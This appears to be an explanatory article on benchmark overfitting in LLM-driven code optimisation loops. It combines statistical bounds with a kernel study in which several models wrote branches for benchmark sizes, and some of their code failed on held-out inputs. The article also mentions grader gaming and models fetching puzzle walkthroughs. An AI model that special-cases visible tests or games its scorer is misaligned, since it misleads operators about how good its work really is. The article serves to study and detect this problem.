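# Overfitting of optimised code to visible benchmarks, and whether telling the model about a holdout reduces it

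## Optimised code, visible benchmarks and holdouts

Code overfits a benchmark when optimisation raises its score there by more than it improves the program on other inputs. The problem is old, but it matters more now that people have large language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) rewrite a program repeatedly while a script keeps the version that scores best. The benchmark used in this process is often small, perhaps a few input sizes or a few dozen tests. A program can do very well on it and be no better anywhere else, and nobody will notice without testing the program on a holdout, a set of inputs reserved for that purpose. Whether telling the model about the holdout leads it to write more general code depends a good deal on exactly what it is told.

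### The optimisation loop

An optimisation loop needs a working program, a language model and a way of scoring programs. In each round the model receives the best program so far (the incumbent), a description of the task and usually some feedback from the previous round, such as error messages and timings. It writes a changed version, the candidate. An ordinary piece of software, the harness, then compiles the candidate, checks its answers, times it and computes a score. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, writes down the rule for the simplest case, with one incumbent and one candidate per round. In words:

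new incumbent = candidate, if score(candidate) > score(incumbent); otherwise the old incumbent stays

AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs instead of a single incumbent, but it still selects code by score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how, in each generation, some of the better-scoring programs go back to the model as parents of the next batch.

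In an invented example, a routine multiplies two n × n matrices, and the harness times it at n = 256, 512 and 1,024. In round 1 the model reorders the loops so that the routine reads memory in sequence, which halves the running time at every size. In round 2 it splits the work across processor cores, but the score drops and the harness discards the change. In round 3 it adds a check that uses specially tuned code when n is exactly 256, 512 or 1,024, and the round 1 code for any other size. The score rises, so the check stays. After the optimisation ends, somebody runs the routine at a fourth size, n = 1,000.

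| Matrix size | Starting program | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10 ms | 5 ms | 2 ms |
| 512 | 80 ms | 40 ms | 16 ms |
| 1,024 | 640 ms | 320 ms | 128 ms |
| 1,000 (not in the benchmark) | 600 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms |

The finished routine is five times as fast as the original on the benchmark but only twice as fast at n = 1,000. Round 1 produced all of the speedup at n = 1,000.

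This is a mild case of the problem, because the finished routine still gives correct answers at every size. If the model had also simplified the general branch in round 3 so that it only worked when n was a multiple of 256, the answers at n = 1,000 would have been wrong. The benchmark score would have been the same, because no benchmark input reaches that branch.

The special case is a fault only when people treat the benchmark score as a measure of matrix multiplication in general. Someone who only multiplies 512-by-512 matrices still gets the full fivefold gain. Choosing a holdout therefore means deciding which inputs the score is supposed to cover.

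### Gap and transfer

The visible benchmark is the set of tests or inputs whose scores determine which candidates the loop keeps. These tests count as visible even if the model never reads them. Papers also call this set the public, validation, training or in-distribution set. The holdout is a set of tests or inputs that the operator keeps out of the loop and uses to score the finished program. An improvement transfers if it also appears on the holdout. In the example, the improvement from round 1 transferred completely, and the one from round 3 did not transfer at all.

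The gap measures how far the two scores have come apart. For tests that a program passes or fails, it is a difference between pass rates:

gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of holdout tests passed)

A program that passes all the visible tests and three quarters of the holdout tests has a gap of 25 percentage points. For running times, one first computes a speedup on each set, meaning the starting program's time divided by the optimised program's time on the same inputs, and then takes the ratio:

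gap = (speedup on the visible benchmark) ÷ (speedup on the holdout)

The matrix routine has a gap of 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. A gap of 1 means that the whole speedup transferred. When a set contains several inputs, the usual summary is the geometric mean of their k speedups (the k-th root of their product), which stops the slowest input from dominating. Wrong answers need separate treatment because a fast wrong answer is useless. Gallego's scoring rule sets the whole score to zero if any answer is wrong.

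Neither formula is enough alone. A speedup of 5 on the visible benchmark and 2 on the holdout gives a gap of 2.5, and so do speedups of 2 and 0.8, but in the second case the optimised program is slower on the holdout than the program it replaced. Reports should therefore give both speedups alongside their ratio. A gap in pass rates may arise partly because the holdout is harder. If the starting program already passed 10 points fewer of the holdout tests, a final gap of 25 points includes 10 that were there before the loop began. Speedups mostly avoid this problem because each one compares the program with its own starting point on the same inputs.

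### Leaked answers and tampering

Two other problems inflate benchmark scores and are often confused with overfitting. One is leaked answers, where the model has seen the solutions in its training data or looks them up during the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some problems in that benchmark, a popular set of software bugs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found models downloading published walkthroughs of the security puzzles they were supposed to solve.

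The other is tampering with the scorer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes programs that exploit the scoring function by returning an unexpected type of data to get a high score.

Overfitting involves no answer key, and the scorer works as designed. The score is also accurate for what it measures, since the routine from round 3 does multiply 512-by-512 matrices five times as fast. The categories are not perfectly distinct, though. CAISI found OpenAI's o4-mini adding special logic for particular test cases, and classifies this as "grader gaming", together with attacks on the scoring. By the definitions used here, it is closer to overfitting, because the tests ran as intended but were too few to expose the special logic.

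### Compilers tuned to SPEC programs

People were overfitting code to benchmarks long before language models could write code. In 1989 the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit consortium that includes computer makers, released a suite of ten programs for comparing processors. One of them, matrix300, only multiplied matrices, and a single line of code accounted for 99% of its running time. That made it an obvious target for companies that write compilers, the software that turns source code into machine instructions and can reorganise the code as it does so.

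*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook note, compares two versions of a compiler on one IBM workstation. The enhanced version made matrix300 more than nine times as fast but had essentially no effect on eight of the ten benchmark programs. With it, the workstation ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as SPEC's reference computer, and the other programs roughly 30 to 140 times as fast. SPEC's overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios, so a ninefold gain on one program was enough to raise it by about a quarter (the tenth root of 9 is 1.25). SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite.

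The compiler used blocking, which means working through a matrix in tiles small enough to stay in the processor's fast memory. Blocking is a sound technique that benefits many programs, but not by a factor of nine. Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, makes the same point about eqntott, another SPEC program, which spent around 80% of its time in one small subroutine. Weicker, then vice chairman of the SPEC committee responsible, also describes checking a suspicious compiler by writing a test program that is "almost the benchmark" but not identical, and seeing whether the compiler treats it similarly. That near-copy is a holdout, although Weicker does not use the word.

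A more recent case looks worse for the compiler. SPEC (2023) published a result for a server with Intel processors, one of many results that used Intel's own compiler. By the end of January 2024, SPEC had attached a ruling to the result about 523.xalancbmk_r, a program that converts XML documents into other formats. It found that the compiler sped this program up with a transformation that used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" and has limited use elsewhere. SPEC kept the existing results in its database for historical reference but said it would publish no more that used the optimisation. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reports over 2,500 affected results, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reports more than 2,600.

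ServeTheHome also compared an affected result with one from a newer Intel chip and a newer compiler that lacked the optimisation. The newer machine was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on 523.xalancbmk_r. The comparison is loose because the servers differed, but the newer chip had a higher clock speed and should have been faster on all ten. ServeTheHome estimates that the optimisation raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. It would have been hard to spot from the scores alone, because 523.xalancbmk_r has only the fourth-highest score of the ten in the result that SPEC published in 2023.

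In its rules for the 2017 suite, SPEC required that an optimisation improve "a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites", but acknowledged that it is sometimes hard to tell which optimisations qualify. The rules for the 2026 suite add a numerical threshold. They ban the "benchmark special", an optimisation tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it would not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. An optimisation is normally exempt if it speeds up at least one piece of such code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with it switched on and off. This is an undemanding test of transfer, since an optimisation that gains 40% on the benchmark and 2% on a single outside program would pass.

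### Program repair

Compiler engineers can deliberately tune for a benchmark, but research on automated program repair shows that overfitting can also happen without anyone intending it. GenProg, a well-known repair tool, starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, some of which the program fails. It makes random edits by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, scores each edited version by the tests it passes, and recombines the better ones until a version passes every test or time runs out. This is an optimisation loop with random mutation in place of the language model.

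*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how well automatically generated repairs did on tests that the repair tool had not used. The researchers used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming class. Each program had two test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that KLEE, a test-generation tool, produced to exercise every branch of a model solution. GenProg and a simpler tool, TrpAutoRepair, repaired the programs against the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the KLEE tests on every patch that passed all of the instructor's. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the KLEE tests. The means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair.

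Smaller visible test suites led to worse patches. More surprisingly, when programs were nearly right to begin with, the tools were more likely to break holdout tests than to fix them. Trimming the patches afterwards did not reduce the overfitting. The programs were tiny (the instructor's versions are 13 to 24 lines long), so there is no reason to expect the 75% to carry over to large software. Le, Thung and colleagues later found the same effect in repair tools that work out a patch by analysing what the program's code means, rather than by trial and error.

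GenProg's patches overfit even though GenProg cannot read the assignment, recognise a benchmark or intend anything. A language model can do at least the first two, and it can also read a message about the holdout. It can write a special case in one step, where random edits might never produce one.

### Three ways to inform a model about a holdout

Existence disclosure means telling the model that a holdout exists without saying what is in it. In the matrix example, the model would be told that its routine will also run at sizes not listed. It isn't given a fourth size to write a special case for, although it might guess one (2,048 would be a natural guess). Apart from lucky guesses, the message can help only by leading the model to write more general code.

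Content disclosure means telling or showing the model what the holdout contains, for instance that the extra size is 1,000. The model can then add a fourth special case for that size. The speedup at n = 1,000 might rise from 2 to 5 and the gap fall from 2.5 to 1, but the code would be no more general, and the routine would be as slow as before at n = 900. Gallego saw language models write this kind of branch for GPU code when the task description named the held-out configuration.

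Holdout score feedback means reporting results on the holdout while the model can still change the program. Even without knowing the hidden input's size, a model told that its last candidate ran 2.0 times as fast on that input can try variations until the number rises. The hidden input has then become part of the visible benchmark. The students in the study by Smith and colleagues received similar feedback. After each submission, they learned how many of the instructor's tests their program had passed, but they never saw the tests. Their fixes overfitted too, and neither repair tool did significantly better.

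The three kinds of disclosure can overlap, since revealing the holdout's contents or scores also reveals that it exists. An experiment that compares models "told about the holdout" with models that were not told is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was disclosed. Holdout scores can also influence the optimisation loop even if the model never sees them. An operator who checks the holdout after every run and starts again whenever the result is disappointing is using the holdout to select programs.

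## Why repeated selection inflates a benchmark score

A program's benchmark score depends partly on how good the program is and partly on how well it happens to suit the benchmark's tests. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring program selects for both. The score can therefore overstate the program's quality even if the model never writes a special case for a test, and the possible overstatement grows as the model receives more scores from the same tests.

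### Selection on noise

Suppose a model writes m equally good candidates, and the harness runs each one on N tests, picked at random from everything the program should handle. A candidate's measured score is its true score plus an error. If results vary from test to test with standard deviation σ, the error has a standard deviation of σ/√N, the standard error. Errors average zero across all candidates, but the top scorer is usually one that got lucky. Its measured score exceeds its true score by roughly

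inflation ≈ σ × √(2 ln m / N)

If 16 candidates would each pass half of all possible tests, and each is scored on 100 pass/fail tests, σ is 0.5 and the standard error is 5 percentage points. The formula gives an inflation of 11.8 points and a winning score of about 62%, which is somewhat too high because the formula is accurate only when m is large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the exact values for normally distributed errors: the best of 16 lies 1.77 standard errors above the average (the formula gives 2.35), and the best of four lies 1.03 above it (the formula gives 1.67). Using the exact value, the winner would score about 59% on the original tests and average 50% on 100 fresh ones.

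*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that the formula is an upper limit even if the candidates differ in quality, provided that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. This is because the winner's error cannot be larger than the largest error among all m candidates, and the formula bounds the expected size of that largest error.

Having few tests inflates the score more than having many candidates. In the example, going from 16 candidates to 256 raises the limit from 11.8 to 16.7 points, while cutting the tests from 100 to 25 doubles the limit. Repeating the same tests doesn't make pass rates more accurate, since a deterministic program passes and fails the same ones every time. Repetition does help with timings, which also vary from run to run, but it reduces only the error from that variation.

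The inflation is often well below what the formula predicts, because all candidates usually run on the same tests. If those tests happen to be easy, every score goes up, so only errors that differ between candidates affect the selection. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the inflation in their own tool for choosing machine-learning models, which had scored dozens of candidates on the test data and reported the best result. It reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of the predicted amount. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared two ways of using 64 questions to choose between eight configurations of one language model. On a general-knowledge test, the winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 18.9 points when each configuration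 answered its own 8 questions, and by 3.1 points when they all answered the same 64. Some of the improvement comes from asking each configuration eight times as many questions.

A loop that proposes one candidate per round also selects on noise, because it keeps only candidates that beat the incumbent. Hu and Tang consider a candidate that is worse than the incumbent by exactly one standard error of the comparison. It still wins about 16% of the time, and in those cases noise has shifted the comparison in its favour by 1.53 standard errors on average. The logged gain therefore averages about half a standard error, even though the change made the program worse by one standard error.

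Hu and Tang also measured the inflation in complete loops, although these optimised prompts, not code. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for classification tasks and mathematical word problems. They produced four rewrites per round for about 20 rounds, and the loop kept a rewrite if it raised the score on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the measured gain in the 16-question loops was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, and none of them improved held-out results over whole runs.

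### Choosing candidates in the light of earlier scores

The formula above assumes a fixed list of candidates, all written before any was scored. In an optimisation loop, each new candidate builds on an incumbent chosen for its score on the same tests, and often on detailed feedback about those tests.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains the effect of repeated selection in machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If m entries are fixed in advance and scored between 0 and 1 on N test examples, the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2m × exp(−2ε²N), so the error grows only with the square root of ln m. This bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of N random results is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality applies to an entry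 only if the entry is independent of the test data. An entry chosen after seeing earlier scores depends on that data, and the error can then grow with the square root of m.

In an extreme example, a contest has 10,000 hidden yes/no answers, and an entrant who knows nothing about them submits 1,000 random lists of answers. The best list will score about 51.6%. The entrant then takes the 500 or so lists that scored above 50% and submits one more list, made up of their majority answer to each question. Each of the 500 agrees with the hidden answers very slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these slight advantages. The final list scores about 57% on the hidden answers but still only 50% on new ones. Blum and Hardt used an attack of this kind to show how quickly an ordinary leaderboard becomes inaccurate.

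### Counting feedback in bits

In an appendix, Gallego derives a limit on this inflation for optimisation loops, using the following quantities:

- The population score of a program is its average result over all the configurations that might occur, weighted by how likely each one is.
- The measured score is its average result over the N configurations in the benchmark, which come at random from the same distribution.
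- B is the difference between the best and the worst possible result on one configuration.
- k is the total amount of feedback, in bits. Learning only whether a candidate beat the incumbent counts as one bit. A standard floating-point number, such as a timing, counts as 64 bits.

The aim is to find a margin r by which the measured score is unlikely to exceed the population score. For a single program written before the benchmark's configurations were drawn, the probability that the measured score exceeds the population score by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

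Once the model's random choices are fixed, each program the loop produces depends only on the feedback so far. With one bit of feedback per round, there is one possible first program, two possible second programs (one for each reply), four possible third programs and so on. These programs form a tree that is fixed before anyone draws the configurations, and the scores only determine which path the loop takes through it. With k bits of feedback, the tree contains at most 2^(k+1) programs, including the starting program.

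The probability that at least one of them has a measured score more than r too high is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), which is 2^(k+1) × exp(−2Nr²/B²). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability β and solving for r gives

r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

With probability at least 1 − β, no program in the run scores more than r above its population score, whatever strategy the model follows. Blum and Hardt used the same tree argument earlier for leaderboards.

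Gallego applies the formula with β = 0.05 to ten rounds on three configurations, the number used in the study's benchmarks. If each round returns one bit, r is about 1.33B. Two scores can never differ by more than B, so this guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 530 configurations. The study's harness in fact reported a speed for each configuration in every round, which amounts to 1,920 bits over ten rounds. Reducing r to 0.1B would then take about 67,000 configurations.

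The same formula covers a fixed list of m programs if ln m replaces (k + 1) ln 2. The table uses the formula to compare a fixed list with the two kinds of feedback, for ten and a thousand rounds.

| Configurations needed for r = 0.1B (β = 0.05) | 10 programs or rounds | 1,000 programs or rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, no feedback | 265 | 495 |
| One bit per round | 530 | 35,000 |
| Three 64-bit numbers per round | 67,000 | 6.7 million |

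One-bit feedback only doubles the requirement over ten rounds, but multiplies it by 70 over a thousand. The bottom row probably exaggerates the danger, because the last digits of a timing are mostly noise and of no use to the model. The bound depends on how much information the feedback could convey, and a model may use very little of it. A large r means that the measured score cannot rule out overfitting, but it is not evidence that a program has overfitted.

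### Programs that come close to the bound

Gallego shows that this upper bound has the right form, rather than being far too pessimistic. The proof assumes a condition called richness. It must be possible to divide the configurations into many equally common groups that a program can tell apart, and to write programs that do better or worse than a reference program by a fixed amount σ on any groups one chooses.

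Suppose there are 12 such groups, perhaps ranges of input size, and a benchmark of 48 configurations. The proposer arranges the groups in six pairs and, for the first pair, submits a variant of the reference program that gains σ on group 1 and loses σ on group 2. The variant's population score is the same as the reference program's because the two groups are equally common. But the benchmark will rarely contain equal numbers of configurations from the two groups. If it has five from group 1 and three from group 2, the variant beats the reference program on the benchmark, and the proposer learns from that single bit which group is over-represented.

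After six comparisons, the proposer combines the answers into a final program that gains σ on the over-represented group of each pair and loses σ on the other group. This program has the same population score as the reference program, but its measured score is higher because every uneven pair adds a net gain.

With k comparisons and 2k groups, the expected inflation is at least (σ/8) × √(2k/N), as long as N is at least 8k. This lower bound grows with the square root of k/N, as the upper bound does, so a better proof could reduce r only by a constant factor. In the example, with σ at its largest possible value of B/2, the lower bound is about 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points in Gallego's simulation and an upper bound of 29 points for six bits of feedback at β = 0.05.

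Ordinary code easily satisfies the assumption, because a size check like the one in the matrix example is enough. Programs in Gallego's study contained such checks. The proof requires comparing each candidate with a fixed reference program, whereas a strict loop compares it with the current incumbent, which is slightly less helpful to the proposer. A harness that reports scores removes this difficulty, because the proposer can then make any comparison.

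When a benchmark has three fixed sizes, the model does not need the pairing trick because it can write a special case for each size. Only B then limits the inflation.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

These bounds describe worst cases. The upper bound holds for every possible strategy, and the lower bound involves a proposer that deliberately exploits the chance features of one benchmark. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, published in 2019, compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Entrants had repeatedly checked their scores on the data behind the public ranking, while the data behind the final ranking was used only once.

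Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a possible explanation on AI agents. They hypothesised that successful machine-learning strategies are simple to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the strategy they keep usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as the type of network, the learning rate and the batch size. If an expert can rebuild the result from a one-line description, the same counting argument, applied to short descriptions instead of feedback, implies that the result contains little information about the test data.

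The agents were all instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus. An "explorer" repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model with it and received the model's score on a validation set, the study's visible benchmark. A "compressor" then read the explorer's records and summarised the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A "reproducer" tried to rebuild the model from the summary and the training data, without the explorer's code or any validation scores. The eight datasets included census records, film reviews, photographs and encyclopedia text. The researchers also scored the explorer's models on a holdout that none of the agents could access.

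The explorer's validation and holdout results stayed close together on all eight datasets, in runs of up to several hundred iterations. The researchers tried to reproduce each of the 41 models that had given an explorer a new best score. With 32-token summaries, the reproducers' validation results matched the explorer's to within 5%, or beat them, in 38 cases, and 64-token summaries produced the same number of successes. Reproducers given an empty summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did convey the strategy.

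In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the best one so far. On every dataset, its holdout results were as good as or slightly better than those of explorers that saw full scores. On the five classification datasets, the gap between validation and holdout accuracy was 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points.

One-bit feedback also let Bertran and colleagues calculate a useful guarantee. They limited each run to 50 submissions and seven improvements, so most replies had to be "no". That leaves about 14 million possible sequences of replies up to the seventh improvement, equivalent to 24 bits of feedback instead of 50. With validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, the margins of error were 0.6 to 2.5 points at 95% confidence.

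The guarantee for the summaries is much weaker. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary could in principle encode more than 500 bits, and the margin with 5,000 validation examples would be about 20 points. The guarantee would also apply only to the reproducer's model. The main evidence that the explorers had not overfitted is therefore the small gaps themselves.

To check that their test could detect overfitting, the researchers then tried to provoke it by telling the explorers that their sole objective was to maximise the validation score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers working from 128-token summaries fell clearly short of the validation result at all 38, and at only 6 of the other 64.

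Besides receiving the instruction, these explorers could open the validation examples and labels directly, and for five of the eight tasks the researchers had made the validation set smaller. For one image dataset, they cut it from 5,000 pictures to 200 and made some of the labels wrong. The explorers typically responded by training their models on the validation examples, which is closer to using leaked answers than to overfitting through scores. Because the instruction and the access changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

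### From training scripts to GPU code

For machine-learning training code, an agent can run through hundreds of rounds of selection without much of a gap, as long as it sees only scores and the validation set contains thousands of examples. It is much less clear that this carries over to kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), which Bertran and colleagues did not test.

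A kernel benchmark may have only three configurations. With β = 0.05, Gallego's formula then gives r ≈ 0.78B even when k is zero, so it can't establish that the measured score is trustworthy, however restricted the feedback or short the summary.

A benchmark may also give more detailed feedback by reporting on several criteria. One explanation for the reassuring record of machine-learning competitions, which goes back to Blum and Hardt, is that people mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best and so learn little about the noise. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that several criteria can weaken this protection, because a submission can then be the best in many ways. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of tests needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows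 in proportion to that logarithm, the number of tests needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using majority votes similar to the one described above. When the attacker saw a separate score for each task, its final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in an average of 95% of trials. When it saw only an overall score, the average was 49%. These attacks were deliberate, and it is not known how often ordinary development causes the same problem. However, a harness that reports the speed on each input size gives detailed feedback like the separate task scores.

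A kernel runs on the benchmark inputs and can check their size, whereas the training script in the compression study's ordinary runs had no access to the validation examples. The rule "use the tuned routine if n is 256, 512 or 1,024" fits easily into 32 tokens. A reproducer that received this rule could write the same special case, and its code would have the same gap.

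## How benchmark-specific code arises

In the kernel experiment, Gallego traces failures on the holdout to particular lines of code. The experiment covers 22 tasks in Metal, Apple's language for programming GPUs. Ten are scientific computations, such as simulations of waves or moving particles, which Gallego (2026) first described in *Metal-Sci*. The other twelve come from cryptography, mostly from zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

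Each task came with a working kernel to start from, three visible configurations and one held-out configuration. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately, in a loop that kept a candidate only if it beat the current best. Runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds, except on one task, where they lasted 25. The harness measured a kernel's speed on each visible configuration as a fraction of the hardware's maximum, and took the geometric mean of the three. After every round, the model saw its speed and correctness on each visible configuration. The harness ran the held-out configuration once, on the final kernel, and never reported the result to the model.

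Of the 66 possible runs, 65 finished, and 53 of those produced a win, meaning a final kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the original on the visible benchmark. Gallego counts a win as transferring if the kernel also gives correct results on the holdout and is at least 1.05 times as fast there. Of the 53 wins, 16 (30%) did not transfer. The table lists these failures and the cause Gallego assigned to each.

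| Cause | Task | Model | Visible speedup | Holdout speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting (9) | Sumcheck | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| | Sumcheck | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.27 | 0.93 |
| | 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| | Carry-less multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 |
| | Merkle tree | GPT-5.5 | 1.41 | 0.95 |
| | FRI folding | GPT-5.5 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| | Fluid simulation | GPT-5.5 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
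| | Poseidon2 hash | GPT-5.5 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| | Ising model | GPT-5.5 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| Wrong results in unmeasured code (2) | Table lookup proof | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | wrong |
| | Monte Carlo sampling | Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | wrong |
| Fitted to the statistics of the data (3) | Bucket sums | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| | Fluid simulation | Opus 4.7 | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| | Ising model | Opus 4.7 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
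| Hardware limit (2) | Number-theoretic transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| | Wave equation | Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

In many of the 37 transfers, the full speedup carried over to the holdout. In one cryptographic task, Opus wrote a kernel that takes its prime number from the input, and the speedup was 2.70 on the visible benchmark and 2.71 on a holdout with a different prime. But the threshold for a transfer is low. On the table lookup proof, a kernel by Opus was 44 times as fast as the original on the visible benchmark and 4.8 times as fast on the holdout, which counts as a transfer even though the two speedups differ by a factor of more than 9. In four other transfers, the task description had accidentally named the held-out configuration, and the model wrote code for it.

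### Branches on measured parameters

Nine of the failures involve fingerprinting, meaning code that behaves differently depending on which benchmark configuration it detects. Most work like the size check in the matrix example, running slower but correct code for any value outside the visible benchmark.

In the sumcheck task, a step in many zero-knowledge proofs, the kernel multiplies matching entries of d tables and adds up the products. In every visible configuration, d was 2. In round 4, Opus added a branch for d = 2 that needs only three multiplications per pair of entries, and left a general loop for all other values. In its note on the change, Opus described d = 2 as "the benchmark case". The holdout used d = 3 and a different prime, so it ran the general loop, which was slower than the original kernel.

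GPT-5.5 went further with the 3D Fourier transform. The original kernel used a fast Fourier transform, an algorithm whose work grows in proportion to N log N for an input of length N. GPT-5.5 replaced it with the following:

```
if N is 32:    routine hand-written for 32
if N is 64:    routine hand-written for 64
if N is 128:   routine hand-written for 128
otherwise:     direct calculation
```

The work in the direct calculation grows with N². At the held-out length of 256, each output takes 256 multiplications, whereas the original kernel takes 8 steps, so the new kernel does about 32 times as much arithmetic. It ran at 0.23 times the original speed, a much smaller slowdown than 32-fold, probably because the original spends a lot of its time moving data. A longer fast transform would have needed more constants than the new kernel's precomputed table, which only covers lengths up to 128.

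The same model also wrote branches for specific grid sizes in the fluid simulation and the Ising model, a simulation of magnetism. It reasoned that "the benchmark sizes are already known". The held-out grids, 192 and 1,536 cells wide, matched none of its branches.

A model can write benchmark-specific code without adding a branch itself. The sumcheck task requires kernels to support two primes, so the code already needs a branch between them. In its kernel, Gemini rewrote the multiplication for the prime used in the visible benchmark and left the multiplication for the other prime unchanged.

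### Overfitting without a branch

Carry-less multiplication, which some encryption schemes depend on, is binary multiplication that adds the partial products without carrying. Opus sped it up by rewriting a shared subroutine to use a 16-entry lookup table for each thread. The compiler copies this subroutine into the kernel at each place the kernel uses it, and the visible configurations have three such places.

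The held-out configuration works with larger numbers and uses the subroutine 15 times. Each GPU thread has a limited number of registers, its fastest storage, and the 15 copies needed more than were available, so the compiler spilled the excess into slower memory. The kernel's results were still correct, but it ran at about a third of its original speed.

The held-out mode does not appear in Opus's reasoning in any of the ten rounds. The finished code contains no check for a benchmark configuration, so a search for suspicious branches would have found nothing. Gemini's kernel for the same task used a method without such a table, and its speedup rose from 3.44 on the visible benchmark to 4.13 on the holdout.

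Gallego classifies this case as fingerprinting because the configuration affects how the code compiles, and therefore how fast the kernel runs. This stretches the term, since one could equally say that Opus chose a technique that suits small kernels and that the benchmark contained no large ones.

### Wrong results in code that never ran

In two runs, the final kernel gave wrong results on the holdout. Both kernels had passed every correctness check during optimisation because no visible configuration used the faulty code.

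Gemini's kernel for the table lookup proof, which shows that every value in a list also occurs in a given table, repeatedly takes remainders after division by a prime. Division is slow on a GPU, so kernels multiply by a precomputed constant instead. Gemini wrote code for two primes, but its constant for the second, about 9 billion, was off by 5. The visible benchmark used only the first prime, so the error did not affect its results. GPT-5.5 wrote similar code with the right constant, and its speedup fell only from 46 on the visible benchmark to 27 on the holdout.

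The other kernel draws random samples from a probability distribution with d dimensions. Opus wrote separate versions for the three visible values, d = 8, 16 and 32, and sent all other values to the version for 32. At the held-out value of 24, the kernel therefore processed 32 entries per sample when the data had only 24. It still produced samples, but their covariance was about ten standard deviations from the correct value.

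Gemini and GPT-5.5 also wrote special versions for this task, and both kernels worked on the holdout, with speedups of 17.6 and 18.6 respectively. Both included a general routine for other dimensions, and GPT-5.5 also wrote a version for d = 24, which was not in the visible benchmark. Special cases are therefore not harmful as long as the code for everything else is good enough.

### Algorithms fitted to the data

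Kernels can also overfit to properties of the data that no parameter describes. The bucket-sum task sorts points on an elliptic curve into buckets by the digits of the random numbers paired with them, then adds up the points in each bucket. In the visible benchmark the numbers were uniformly distributed, so the buckets filled evenly. Gemini assigned each bucket to one thread, which added that bucket's points one after another.

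The held-out configuration drew the numbers from a Zipf distribution, in which a few values are very common, so about 38% of the points fell into a single bucket. One thread then did most of the work while the others waited, and the speedup dropped from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus instead used a list sized for the expected number of points, with a slow fallback for overflow. The list never overflowed when the buckets filled evenly, but it did on the Zipf data, and Opus's speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18, just enough to count as a transfer.

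The other two failures in this group are much less clear. In the Ising model, Opus changed how the kernel stores a small table. This made the kernel faster on the smallest grid but slowed it to 0.96 times the original speed on both larger grids. The loop kept the change because the geometric mean still rose by 13%, which implies a speedup of almost 1.6 times on the smallest grid. On the held-out grid, whose size is between the two larger ones, the final kernel ran at 0.94 times the original speed. In the fluid simulation, limiting the number of threads per group had a similar effect.

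### Gains that the hardware hides

The last two failures involve no overfitting. A kernel's speed depends on both how fast the GPU can calculate and how fast it can move data. If the original kernel already moves data as fast as the memory allows, no rewrite that moves the same data can be faster.

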